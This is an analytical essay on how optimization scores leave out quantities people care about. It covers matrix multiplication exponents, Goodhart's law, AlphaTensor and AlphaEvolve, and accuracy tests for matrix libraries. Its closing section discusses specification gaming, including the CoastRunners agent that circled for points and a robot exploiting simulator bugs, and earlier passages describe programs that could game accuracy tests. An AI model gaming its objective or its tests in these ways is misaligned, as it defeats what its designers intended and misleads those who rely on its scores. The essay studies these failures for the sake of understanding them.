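*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different and whose nodes each read at most three bits. A sorting network gives one such test, since it puts equal words next to each other. Companion papers prove that these networks can't be smaller than a certain limit. Compressing them repeatedly would shrink them below that limit, so no such algorithm can exist.

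The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, no matter how many additions are used. This bound is weak for small matrices. For n = 4 it gives 12, although the product has 16 entries, and it exceeds n² only when n is above 16. It overtakes 2.5n² at n = 625.

The formal proof in Lean covers a slightly different statement. Maier describes it as being about programs built from constants, inputs, additions, subtractions and multiplications, where every operation counts as one unit. Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the product as an exact polynomial identity. The exponent is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the growth rates that such programs can achieve. The theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4 over every field. The formalisation also includes exact exponents for some rectangular matrices.

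The formal statement omits division, though the written theorem allows it. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite fields. The formal statement also omits the bound for each size.

The October formalisation had covered only the upper bound, for complex numbers. Pass used Aristotle to formalise his own version, in which every coefficient is a fraction. His formalisation took about 3,600 lines of Lean. OpenAI's took about 20,700, but that includes a lot of general-purpose code.

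### What the exponent leaves out

The formal definition of ω counts additions as well as multiplications, so it reflects total arithmetic better than the number of products does. But like big-O notation, it ignores constant factors, so methods that take 10n^2.25 and 10¹⁰⁰n^2.25 operations have the same exponent.

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". By a rough estimate from the inequalities in Pass's proof, the first scheme that beats Strassen's exponent is for matrices with more than 10²⁰⁰ rows, even with the most favourable choice of c and of the number of variables. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store such a matrix. For smaller matrices, the scheme is useless even for a single level of recursion. Pass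 wanted a self-contained proof rather than a small scheme, so other people may find much smaller ones. The size would still have to fall enormously before a scheme was practical.

Getting closer to 9/4 makes this worse. For every margin γ above zero, Pass has a different algorithm that takes on the order of n^(9/4+γ) operations, and smaller margins require larger schemes.

Small improvements in the exponent would matter little even if the constants stayed the same. The August gain of 0.000162 would reduce the number of operations by about 0.3% for matrices with a billion rows.

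The lower bound is also a poor guide to how fast practical methods could become. It implies that any method needs at least 319 million multiplications or divisions for matrices with 8,192 rows. Strassen's method, applied all the way down to single numbers, uses about 97 billion multiplications, roughly 300 times as many. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out methods far faster than today's at the sizes people use, but the upper bound doesn't show how to build one.

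The exponent was once a better proxy for practical speed. Strassen's method lowered it from 3 to 2.807 with a scheme small enough to write on a postcard, and the method does run faster on real chips. The exponent stopped tracking practical speed as later improvements came to depend on ever larger constructions. It also never accounted for rounding error or the movement of data.

### A question in its own right

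Many of the people who worked on ω would reply that they were never trying to speed up a computer. Renfei Zhou, who has worked on several of the recent bounds, told Quanta Magazine that the point was to see how close to 2 the exponent can get, and whether 2 "can be achieved in theory". In Quanta's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Chris Umans of Caltech said he wanted the exponent to be two "because it's beautiful".

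Their goal was to find ω, and the 2026 result settles it, even if Umans didn't get the answer he wanted. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls the exponent a "central mystery of algorithms". Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had long doubted his colleagues' confidence that ω = 2, but the value surprised him less than the fact that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2. The answer also matters elsewhere in theory, because researchers state the running times of many graph and linear algebra algorithms in terms of ω.

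I think this reply explains why theorists cared, but papers on the subject often also cite practical uses. Dupont and colleagues open theirs with machine learning and computer graphics. A bound of 2.371177, or of 9/4, will not make programs in either field run faster.

Theorists also wanted to know why the exponent has the value it does. Aaronson expects it may take years to understand the new solutions. That seems too pessimistic for the upper bound, since Pass, Shpilka, Amanov and colleagues, and Doğan and colleagues all published expositions within five weeks of its release. The proof of the lower bound is much longer and depends on several other new manuscripts, so explaining it will probably take more work.

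## What happens to the quantities left out of the score

As mathematicians lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, the constant factors it leaves out grew enormously. The growth factors of AlphaTensor's methods show no such regular pattern. They vary widely, even though all the methods use 49 multiplications. How an omitted quantity changes depends on how it is connected to the score and how hard the search optimizes that score.

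### A shared budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a case in which everything people value draws on the same limited resources. They describe the world by L attributes, each a number that people would like to be higher. The function U gives people's overall satisfaction. The function C gives resource use relative to the budget and must not exceed zero. Both functions rise whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value.

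The designers then write a score that depends on only some of the attributes. A machine gradually changes the world to raise the score, always staying within the budget. The score either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the score. The score would rise, so the process would not have settled. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the omitted attribute and the machine has no instruction to reduce it.

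Ending at the floor isn't always bad, since the floor may be a comfortable place. To see when it is bad, take two attributes, x and y, with a budget of x + y ≤ 4 and

U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

The score includes attribute x but not attribute y. Each extra unit of x or y halves what is still missing from that attribute. A negative value means the attribute is worse than some baseline.

| x (in the score) | y (omitted) | Satisfaction U |
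|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The score rises in every row. The first step also raises satisfaction, because the extra unit of x adds 0.25 and the lost unit of y subtracts only 0.125. When y falls from −5 to −6, the same trade adds about 0.001 and subtracts 32. If the floor for y is 0, satisfaction ends at 0.94, somewhat lower than at the start. If the floor is −10, it ends at about −1,022.

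The second theorem gives the general conditions for unlimited harm. For every level of satisfaction, the set of states that reach it within the resource limit must be compact, which here means roughly that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either exceeding the limit or dropping below that level. If this holds, any score that leaves something out eventually drives satisfaction below any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails for some level, a machine can push at least one incomplete score as far as possible while satisfaction keeps returning to that level.

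The conclusion fails if people in the example care only about the sum x + y. Then 1,000 and −996 are as good as 2 and 2, and the machine can keep trading one for the other without hurting anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to rule this out. Diminishing returns here means that as an attribute grows, the value of one more unit, relative to the resources it requires, shrinks towards zero.

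Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Satisfaction is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score is the sum of revenue and quality, maximizing it gives about 7.07 to each and nothing to diversity or well-being, so satisfaction is only 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the score, and every time satisfaction ended up lower than at the start.

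An incomplete score can still be useful for a while, as the first step in the table shows. Small increases in the score provably raise satisfaction if the machine wastes nothing and the score contains the attributes that matter most per unit of budget. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. If the machine's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the present situation, however little information people can give about what they want. In the same model, a sufficiently capable machine with an incomplete objective causes a catastrophe.

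### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A proxy can fail even without a shared budget. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better players, but the tallest person is probably not the best player. Suppose the score is the goal plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the error's standard deviation is half the goal's. A candidate that scores 5 above average will then, on average, be only 4 above average on the goal.

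*Extremal* Goodhart is the problem described earlier, in which a strong search leaves the range where proxy and goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant use wind speed to distinguish two causes. A gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Even with a perfect gauge, a rule relating wind speed to height that was learned near the ground fails above a certain layer of the atmosphere, because the relationship changes there.

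In *causal* Goodhart, people raise the measure in a way that changes how it relates to the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking may raise their scores on two tests but weaken the relationship between those scores. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure without improving learning.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

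An exact check deals with part of each problem.

| Form | What an exact check removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Lucky measurements, such as a program timed while its chip ran unusually fast | Candidates whose true score is better than their value, such as a method with few multiplications and many additions |
| Extremal | Scorers that go wrong on strange candidates, such as polygons with crowded vertices | Relationships that stop holding, such as the one between the exponent and practical speed |
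| Causal | Changes to the reported score that leave the candidate as it was | Changes to the candidate that affect little except the score, such as removing a copy that costs the processor almost nothing |
| Adversarial | Invalid entries, if the check covers every input | Valid entries that sacrifice something the organisers wanted but did not score |

The polygon scorer's problem was like that of the overloaded gauge, whereas the exponent's is like that of the upper atmosphere. The arithmetic behind the exponent was already correct, so improving it did not fix the problem.

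Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form is unavoidable with an inexact metric. A metric is inexact in this sense if it differs from the goal, so even a perfectly computed count of multiplications is inexact for someone who wants speed.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right. Goodhart wrote about a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, but in the basketball example extra height still predicts a better player, just by less than one might hope. A designer can usually accept that. The extremal form is more dangerous because it may not show up among ordinary candidates.

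### When harder selection backfires

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter, for several distributions of the discrepancy. In their theorems they write M = G + ξ, which puts the discrepancy ξ on the other side from where it was in the earlier equation, so a large ξ means that the score M overstates the goal G.

Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare a perfect candidate (G = 1) with a worthless one (G = 0). To score at least m, the perfect candidate needs a discrepancy ξ of at least m − 1, and the worthless one needs at least m. The table shows how many times as likely the perfect candidate is to reach the required score as the worthless one. In the middle column, ξ has an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. In the last column, it follows a power law in which the chance that ξ exceeds x falls as x^(−2.5) for x above 0.1.

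| Required score | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22,026 | 401 |
| 2 | 22,026 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 22,026 | 1.27 |
| 101 | 22,026 | 1.03 |

With the exponential distribution, the perfect candidate's advantage never changes. The average G of the selected candidates rises to about 0.90 and stays there, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With the power law, a score of 101 is almost entirely due to luck. The average G first rises and then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. With a normal distribution, whose extreme values are much rarer, the perfect candidate's advantage keeps growing as the required score rises.

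The goal can have extreme values too, and then it matters which tail is thicker. If both tails follow power laws and the goal's is thicker, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates approaches 1, so hard optimisation makes the proxy more trustworthy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for thick-tailed discrepancies. If M and G have a correlation of ρ over all candidates, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

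√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the strictest safe selection is the top 48%. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. A search that kept the best of a million independent candidates would need a correlation within a trillionth of 1. The rule alone isn't cause for alarm, because no published data show that the discrepancies in these searches have thick tails. But it does show that a high correlation gives little assurance when selection is very strict.

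A small trial might not reveal the problem. In one of their examples, where both tails follow power laws and the discrepancy has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative only when selection is limited to roughly the best one in four million.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user who gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown before. The measure and the goal used the same formula, except that one number in the measure was wrong, so it underestimated how much the user's preferences would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the highest score of any version was 56,539. The one wrong number was enough to produce this gap, though in a toy model built to show it.

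Most of these theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops that assumption and finds that the result can reverse. In one example, large discrepancies tend to occur where G is small, and a discrepancy with a thinner power-law tail makes G fall towards zero faster. Dependence makes less difference if both quantities are normal and G varies more than the discrepancy. The correlation among the top candidates still goes to zero, but G keeps rising, which the paper calls benign.

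In AlphaDev's work on sorting exactly three numbers, the correlation between a program's length and its running time was 1.00 to two decimal places, so it could have been as low as 0.995. In that case, under the rule, selection should go no narrower than the top 10%. AlphaDev took the shortest program it could find, and Neri's slightly longer one ran faster. This mild loss may have more to do with the kinds of instruction Neri used than with selecting from the extreme tail.

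### Three kinds of omitted quantity

A designer who doesn't know the distribution of the discrepancy can still ask how each omitted quantity changes as the score improves. The quantity may improve too, be unaffected, or get worse.

A search can improve a quantity left out of its score if that quantity tends to improve with the score. AlphaDev's score did not include instruction cache space, but shorter programs usually take up less of it. Ballard and colleagues report that matrix multiplication methods with fewer nonzero coefficients tend to have smaller growth factors, because the growth factor adds up the sizes of those coefficients. A search for methods with fewer nonzero coefficients would therefore tend to improve accuracy as well. For multiplying a 2×3 matrix by a 3×2 matrix, they found more than 10,000 methods with 11 multiplications, the fewest possible. One of them, which uses Strassen's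 method on part of the problem and the schoolbook method on the rest, was better than all the others on the number of nonzero coefficients and on both quantities that determine the error bound.

A quantity is *indifferent* if the score carries no information about it. The growth factors of AlphaTensor's methods seem to be indifferent, at least among methods with 49 multiplications. So does the order of ties in the two three-comparator networks, only one of which is stable. Ballard and colleagues' 479 methods for multiplying 4×2 by 2×3 matrices all use 20 multiplications, but they have 208 different combinations of nonzero coefficients and error quantities.

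If most of the candidates with a given score are inaccurate, a search that ignores accuracy will usually return an inaccurate one. Fawzi and colleagues report the range of growth factors, but users can't tell from a range what to expect from a typical method. There were thousands of methods to choose from, so the one that beat Strassen's is weak evidence that using few multiplications favours accuracy.

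Quantities that *compete* with the score get worse as it improves. The clearest case is the entrywise error bound, because Miller proved that no method with fewer than n³ operations can satisfy it. The larger constants that come with lower exponents are weaker evidence of competition, because they are a pattern among known constructions and somebody may find a scheme with smaller constants.

The growth factor can be of either kind, depending on which methods one compares. It varies widely among methods with the same number of multiplications, but its lowest achievable value tends to get worse as the number of multiplications falls. In the earlier comparison of 4×4 methods, the lowest growth factor was 4 with 64 multiplications, 96 with 49 and 148 with 48. For 2×2 matrices, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) prove that no method with seven multiplications can get below about 11.755 in the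 smoother version of the growth factor that they minimise. The schoolbook method, which uses eight multiplications, has a value of 8.

Ballard and colleagues found the same trade-off when they plotted many practical methods by speed and accuracy. Most lay close to a single line, along which fewer operations meant a weaker error bound. Still, methods with similar error bounds can differ somewhat in speed. One level of a 3×3 method with 23 multiplications has roughly the same error bound, relative to the schoolbook method, as one level of Strassen's, but it uses about 85% of the schoolbook multiplications, compared with 87.5% for Strassen's.

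The search in AlphaTensor was stuck at 49 multiplications, where it could find many methods, and its score did not favor the accurate ones. The scatter in its results reflects this, so it is not evidence that accuracy is unrelated to the number of multiplications in general.

### Where the budget model fits and where it doesn't

Hash functions fit the budget model best. Reading more of a key takes time but spreads the keys more evenly over the table, so speed and avoiding collisions draw on the same budget. The fastest function ignores the key and sends every record to the same position. With 1,000 records stored there, finding one would take about 500 comparisons on average. By the first theorem, a search that scored only speed would drive collisions to this worst case.

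Even here, the search might do no harm at first. If the existing hash function wastes instructions, a better one could be faster with no more collisions. Once that waste is gone, further speed-ups bring more collisions. Mankowitz and Michi announced in June 2023 that AlphaDev had found a hash function about 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, but that speed-up doesn't show whether collisions increased.

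The model fits the growth factor badly because its argument requires that a small sacrifice of the omitted attribute produce a small gain in the score. The number of multiplications is always whole, so doubling the error of a method with 49 multiplications can't lower the count to 48.5. For 2×2 matrices, no exact method uses fewer than seven, however large its rounding errors. Once a search reaches the lowest count it can find, larger rounding errors can't improve the score, so optimizing the score doesn't push them to an extreme.

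The entrywise error bound does trade off against the score, but it is lost all at once, whereas y declines step by step in the worked example. A single level of Strassen's method is enough to lose the guarantee, so it is already gone before anyone finds a method with fewer multiplications. Most of the harm to someone who needs the guarantee therefore came with Strassen's method in 1969, before any automated search.

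Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that people always want more of every attribute. Someone who needs six correct digits may not care about a seventh, so accuracy can fall to six digits before they lose anything. The model would need a separate U for each kind of user.

The exact check keeps the search from trading correctness for a higher score. A search that scored only length would return an empty program, which sorts nothing. AlphaDev couldn't raise its score that way because the score also depended on correct output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. If the machine has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the score otherwise matches what people want, then any gain in the score is a real gain. They add that this condition is hard to meet when nobody can list all the attributes. An exact check meets it only for the attributes somebody thought to test.

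Finally, the machine in the model changes the only world there is, while a search for algorithms usually adds an option. Anyone who needs the accuracy of the schoolbook method can still use it, even though AlphaTensor found faster ones. Leaving a quantity out of the score starts to hurt people when a new method replaces the old one for everyone. This happened when the libc++ maintainers accepted AlphaDev's routines, which made sorting long lists of floating-point numbers slightly slower on one Intel chip.

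## Adding the missing quantity to the score

When a score leaves out something people care about, the obvious repair is to add it. A search could add rounding error to its score and still check the score exactly, because a computer can calculate the growth factor of a method with rational coefficients without rounding. The difficulty is deciding how to combine the growth factor with the number of multiplications. Among three of the 4×4 methods compared earlier, none beats another on both measures. The schoolbook method has 64 multiplications and a growth factor of 4, Strassen's method applied twice with swapped halves has 49 and 96, and the more accurate rational version has 48 and 148.

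There are four common ways to choose, and each requires people to know something different in advance.

| Repair | What people need to know in advance |
|---|---|
| Add a weighted term to the score | How much of one quantity is worth one unit of the other |
| Set a hard limit | The worst value they would accept |
| Search again among candidates that tie on the first score | That no gain in the second quantity could justify a worse first score |
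| Let people choose afterwards | Which kinds of candidate the search has to keep for them |

A weighted score might be the number of multiplications plus λ times the growth factor, where lower is better. The rational version then scores best if λ is below about 0.019, Strassen's from there up to about 0.163, and the schoolbook method above that. Few users could say whether their λ is 0.01 or 0.1. AlphaTensor's running-time reward had this form, with a fixed weight between speed and the number of multiplications.

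A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose somebody found a method with 56 multiplications and a growth factor of 60. It would beat Strassen's only if λ were above 0.194 and the schoolbook method only if λ were below 0.143, so it wouldn't have the best score at any weight. Yet it would be the best choice for someone who needs a growth factor of at most 60.

Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that when people's preferences are not linear, a combined reward would break this assumption, which makes it impossible to combine the objectives beforehand in many such frameworks.

 

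The growth factor is the largest of several totals, so it doesn't split into a reward for each move. A designer could still add it to the reward at the end of the game, as Fawzi and colleagues did with running time.

A hard limit avoids having to weigh one quantity against another, but a small change in the limit can sharply change the result. With a limit of 100 on the growth factor, Strassen's method wins with 49 multiplications. With a limit of 90, only the schoolbook method qualifies, and it uses 15 more multiplications.

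Dumas and colleagues looked for more accurate methods, but again only among those tied at 48 multiplications. Such a search cannot return the method with 49 multiplications and a growth factor of 96.

Letting people choose after the search requires the least foresight. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends keeping the objectives separate when nobody can write down the user's preferences. But people can choose only from what the search returns. For example, AlphaTensor found thousands of methods with 49 multiplications, and none had a growth factor below 136.

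### Several scores in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can use all of these repairs. Its evaluation function can return several scores, and its database keeps programs that do well on different ones. Novikov and colleagues report that extra scores often improve results even when people care about only one. They suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the language model more varied examples. This is plausible, but when they tested AlphaEvolve with one component removed at a time, they didn't include a version with a single score.

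AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for matrix multiplication methods. One score was the lowest number of multiplications a program reached, and another was the fraction of random starts that reached it. The second score is useful only because it helps the search distinguish a program that reliably reaches 49 multiplications from one that did so by chance. The evaluator also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking the method, which acts as a hard limit on numerical error in the coefficients.

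Neither score measured the rounding errors that users of the finished method would get. One of AlphaEvolve's programs did add a small penalty for large coefficients, with the comment "stability". This probably refers to the stability of the search, although smaller coefficients can also reduce the growth factor. AlphaEvolve can handle several scores, but that doesn't help with a quantity that nobody asks it to measure.

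Programs can also be evaluated in stages. Each new program first runs on small or easy tests, and only promising programs go on to harder tests that need more computation. This saves computing time, but it assumes that early results predict later ones. A program that is slow on small inputs but excellent on large ones might be rejected before it is tested on the large ones.

For FlashAttention, the search compared each modified program with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. For data centre scheduling, people preferred AlphaEvolve to a neural network partly for a reason outside the score: engineers can read and debug a short piece of code and predict what it will do.

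### Three grades for accuracy

Chips built for machine learning multiply low-precision numbers much faster than high-precision ones. Programmers therefore use emulation, which splits each high-precision number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast hardware and combines the results. Two such methods, Ozaki I and Ozaki II, use one scale for each row of A and each column of B, so numbers much smaller than others in the same row or column can lose digits or become zero.

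Users often can't inspect the code, because it belongs to a chip maker. Demmel and colleagues therefore propose public tests that assign a grade to any program for matrix multiplication. Each grade corresponds to a limit on the error in an entry of C. The limit is the product of the rounding unit ε, a factor that depends on n, and the quantity in the table.

| Grade | Quantity that limits the error in cᵢⱼ | Typical method |
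|---|---|---|
| A | The sum of the sizes of the products that make up cᵢⱼ | Schoolbook, in ordinary floating point |
| B | Largest entry in row i of A × largest entry in column j of B | Emulation with a fixed number of digits |
| C | Largest entry of A × largest entry of B | Strassen's |

A and C are the entrywise and normwise bounds, and B lies between them.

In a 2024 talk, *How to grade the accuracy of an implementation of the BLAS*, Demmel, Li and colleagues first proposed a more ambitious plan: "reverse engineer" the algorithm from its outputs, then apply the known error analysis for it. They had given this up by 2026 because the number of possible algorithms kept growing, people kept finding cleverer ways to defeat the tests, and nobody could predict what a language model might come up with. A library can also switch between algorithms depending on the input. Most users lose little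 from the change, since they only need to know how large the errors can be.

### How the tests developed

Test 1a fills two matrices, A and B, with random numbers, then sets some rows of A and columns of B to zero. The schoolbook method adds up zeros and gets exactly zero in the matching rows and columns of the product, C. Strassen's method gets those zeros by cancelling larger numbers, which usually leaves small rounding errors. With 32 rows, C should contain 768 zeros, and Strassen's method got 524 of them wrong.

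This test fails against outside scaling, the remedy that divides each row of A and each column of B by its size. A program can't divide a row of zeros by its size, so it has to handle such rows separately and write zeros into the answer. With scaling, Strassen's method got all 768 right, although the program still used Strassen's method everywhere else.

Test 1b therefore hides the zeros by pairing a row such as (3, 0, 5, 0) with a column such as (0, 2, 0, 7), so that every product is zero although neither the row nor the column is all zeros. Scaling no longer helps, but an audience member at a talk suggested another trick, replacing every suspiciously small result with zero.

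Test 1c counters that trick by putting a tiny number, about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, in the same position of some of these rows and columns. The correct result is then about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of zero, so a program that rounds small results to zero gets it wrong.

| Program | Wrong in Test 1a (of 768) | Wrong in Test 1b (of 16) | Wrong in Test 1c (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ozaki I and Ozaki II | 0 | 0 | 8 |
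| Strassen's | 524 | 15 | 14 |
| Strassen's with scaling | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Strassen's with scaling and small results set to zero | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A second series of tests developed similarly. Test 2a multiplies huge entries of A by tiny entries of B, so all the products have ordinary sizes. Both Ozaki programs lost the tiny entries and returned only zeros. They passed once they used inside scaling, which shrinks a column of A and enlarges the matching row of B. Test 2b shifts each row and column by a different amount, so every column of A contains both huge and tiny entries and scaling whole columns cannot help. Test 2c also changes some signs, in case a program detects matrices with only positive entries and switches to a slower method for them.

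Test 3, which separates B from C, requires a specific number for the factor in each error limit, but the definition of the grades allows any fixed power of n. Demmel and colleagues use n² for grade B, which is 1,024 for 32 rows. Strassen's method with outside scaling reached 1,200 and narrowly failed, even though Demmel and colleagues conclude in their own analysis that such scaling can earn it a B.

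### The grades that real libraries received

Demmel and colleagues tested five widely used libraries: Netlib BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and Nvidia's cuBLAS. All five received an A for every size tested, from 32 to 1,024 rows, and for every range of entries, the widest being 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰. Research versions of Ozaki I and Ozaki II received a B overall, but an A when the entries were all of similar magnitude. A plain version of Strassen's method received a C.

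The cuBLAS result is the most interesting because the team had switched on its emulation. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library makes accuracy a hard limit and checks it for every pair of matrices. For each row and column, it adds the largest exponent in the row to the largest in the column and subtracts the largest exponent among their products.

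For the row (1, 2⁻⁴⁰) and the column (2⁻⁴⁰, 1), the largest exponent in each is 0 and both products have exponent −40, so the result is 0 + 0 + 40 = 40. The emulation therefore needs about 40 binary digits on top of the usual 53. With only 53, it would keep about 13 binary digits of each small number, or four decimal digits. If a pair of matrices needs more digits than is practical, the library uses ordinary double precision instead.

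These checks took less than 10% of the running time. With 55 digits, emulation ran up to 2.3 times as fast as ordinary double precision on one Nvidia chip and up to 13.2 times as fast on another. In a QR decomposition, fixing the number of digits at 55 was slightly faster than letting the library choose it, but the errors grew with the size of the matrix. When the library chose the number, the results stayed as accurate as double precision.

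On the widest ranges in Test 2, cuBLAS switched to ordinary double precision, so its A there applies to the ordinary routine. When Demmel and colleagues gave the library a false range, its errors matched those of Ozaki I. *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication* (2026) reports another run of Test 2c, with entries from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁴⁰. Ozaki II with a fixed 53 digits did not get an A, while three rules that adapt the number of digits got one at every size and range tested.

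### Does it matter that the new score is a proxy too?

Every time designers add a missing quantity to the score, they leave a new gap between the score and the goal. A grade, for example, covers only the matrix sizes, inputs and hardware that somebody tested, so tests can prove that a program doesn't deserve its grade but not that it does. Similarly, running time on one chip is a proxy for running time on the chips that users own.

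Dumas and colleagues' search relies on several proxies. The team minimised a smoother quantity as a proxy for the growth factor, which is itself a proxy for the errors on users' own matrices. The number of zero coefficients is a proxy for the number of operations.

The regress does little harm if each gap is much smaller than the last. The older test code for these libraries already used the grade A bound, but with a factor of 1/√ε, or about 95 million in double precision. For 32 rows, Demmel and colleagues use a factor of 32, which is still a choice but allows far less error.

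A measurement that the search never used can show whether the gaps between the score and the designers' goal are shrinking. If the score keeps improving while that measurement stalls or gets worse, changing the score has mostly replaced one gap with another. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues kept half of the matrix sizes out of the search for a tiling rule, and Google measured its data centres after introducing the scheduling rule. A sudden reversal on a slightly different test is also a warning, as when Strassen's method with scaling went from no errors in Test 1a to 14 out of 16 in Test 1b because its perfect result had depended on the form of the first test.

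Demmel and colleagues have no proof that their latest tests are safe from such tricks. They expect that a program would need a lot of computation to recognise only the test inputs. A program that recognised all the difficult inputs and treated them carefully would deserve its grade. They also suggest hiding several tests at random positions inside one large matrix and using secret random numbers to generate them. These measures make cheating harder, but they can't reveal a kind of difficult input that nobody has thought of.

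### When a theorem closes the gap

Some scores need no repair because a theorem connects them to the goal. The transfer theorems for cap sets are one example, and the cuBLAS check is another. To save time, the library estimates the exponents from blocks of numbers instead of comparing every pair. Schwarz and colleagues prove that this shortcut can lead the library to use too many digits, but never fewer than the full calculation would require, so a poor estimate can slow the library down without making its results less accurate.

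People who search for a lower matrix multiplication exponent don't need to add normwise accuracy to their score, because stable methods can reach essentially the same exponent. Miller's theorem rules out any repair that would give a fast method entrywise accuracy and keep it fast.

A theorem can also show that a lower grade is good enough. Cholesky decomposition is a standard way to solve linear equations whose matrix is symmetric and positive definite, as in many problems of fitting a model to data. Demmel and colleagues prove that if the underlying routines earn an A or a B, the decomposition satisfies a strong error bound that doesn't get worse when a variable's units change. With a C, it satisfies only a weaker bound, unless the program first rescales the matrix, which takes on the order of n² operations. Someone who uses matrix multiplication only for Cholesky decomposition therefore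 doesn't need an A. The proof covers the simplest way of dividing the matrix into blocks, and the same result is still a conjecture for LU and QR decompositions.

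## Does this count as specification gaming?

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A search that saves a multiplication but returns a less accurate method seems to fit that definition. The argument that AlphaTensor's methods are an example of specification gaming has three premises.

1. AlphaTensor satisfied its literal objective, which was to use few multiplications.
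2. It did not achieve what its designers intended, which was fast and accurate multiplication.
3. The pressure to use fewer multiplications explains the difference.

The definition doesn't mention pressure, but if pressure weren't required, a method that became slow only because a new chip came out would count as gaming.

### The boat race

All three premises hold in the standard case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more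 than human players. Circling earned more points than finishing the course normally could, so the pressure to score explains why the agent abandoned the race.

Some of AlphaEvolve's runs fit the definition just as well, such as those that produced polygons with crowded vertices. The fault there was in the scorer's arithmetic, but Krakovna and colleagues also count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Cases like AlphaTensor's, where the computer calculated the score correctly, are harder to classify.

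### Did AlphaTensor miss its designers' goal?

Fawzi and colleagues write that their reward of −1 per move "optimizes for rank", and they list numerical stability among the metrics they did not consider. When they wanted speed on a particular chip, they added running time to the reward. Judging by these statements, they wanted fewer multiplications from some runs and shorter running times from others, and AlphaTensor achieved both.

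On the other hand, AlphaTensor's designers promise "faster" algorithms in their paper's title and say they focus on practical ones. Designers can also want things they never write down, and these designers presumably would have preferred accurate methods. But a result can lack some of what its designers would have liked and still be what they were looking for. A method with fewer multiplications is useful to someone who wants to know how few are enough, unlike a boat that never finishes, which is no use for winning races. AlphaTensor's best-known result, the method with 47 multiplications, also has no rounding error, because it uses arithmetic modulo 2, which is exact.

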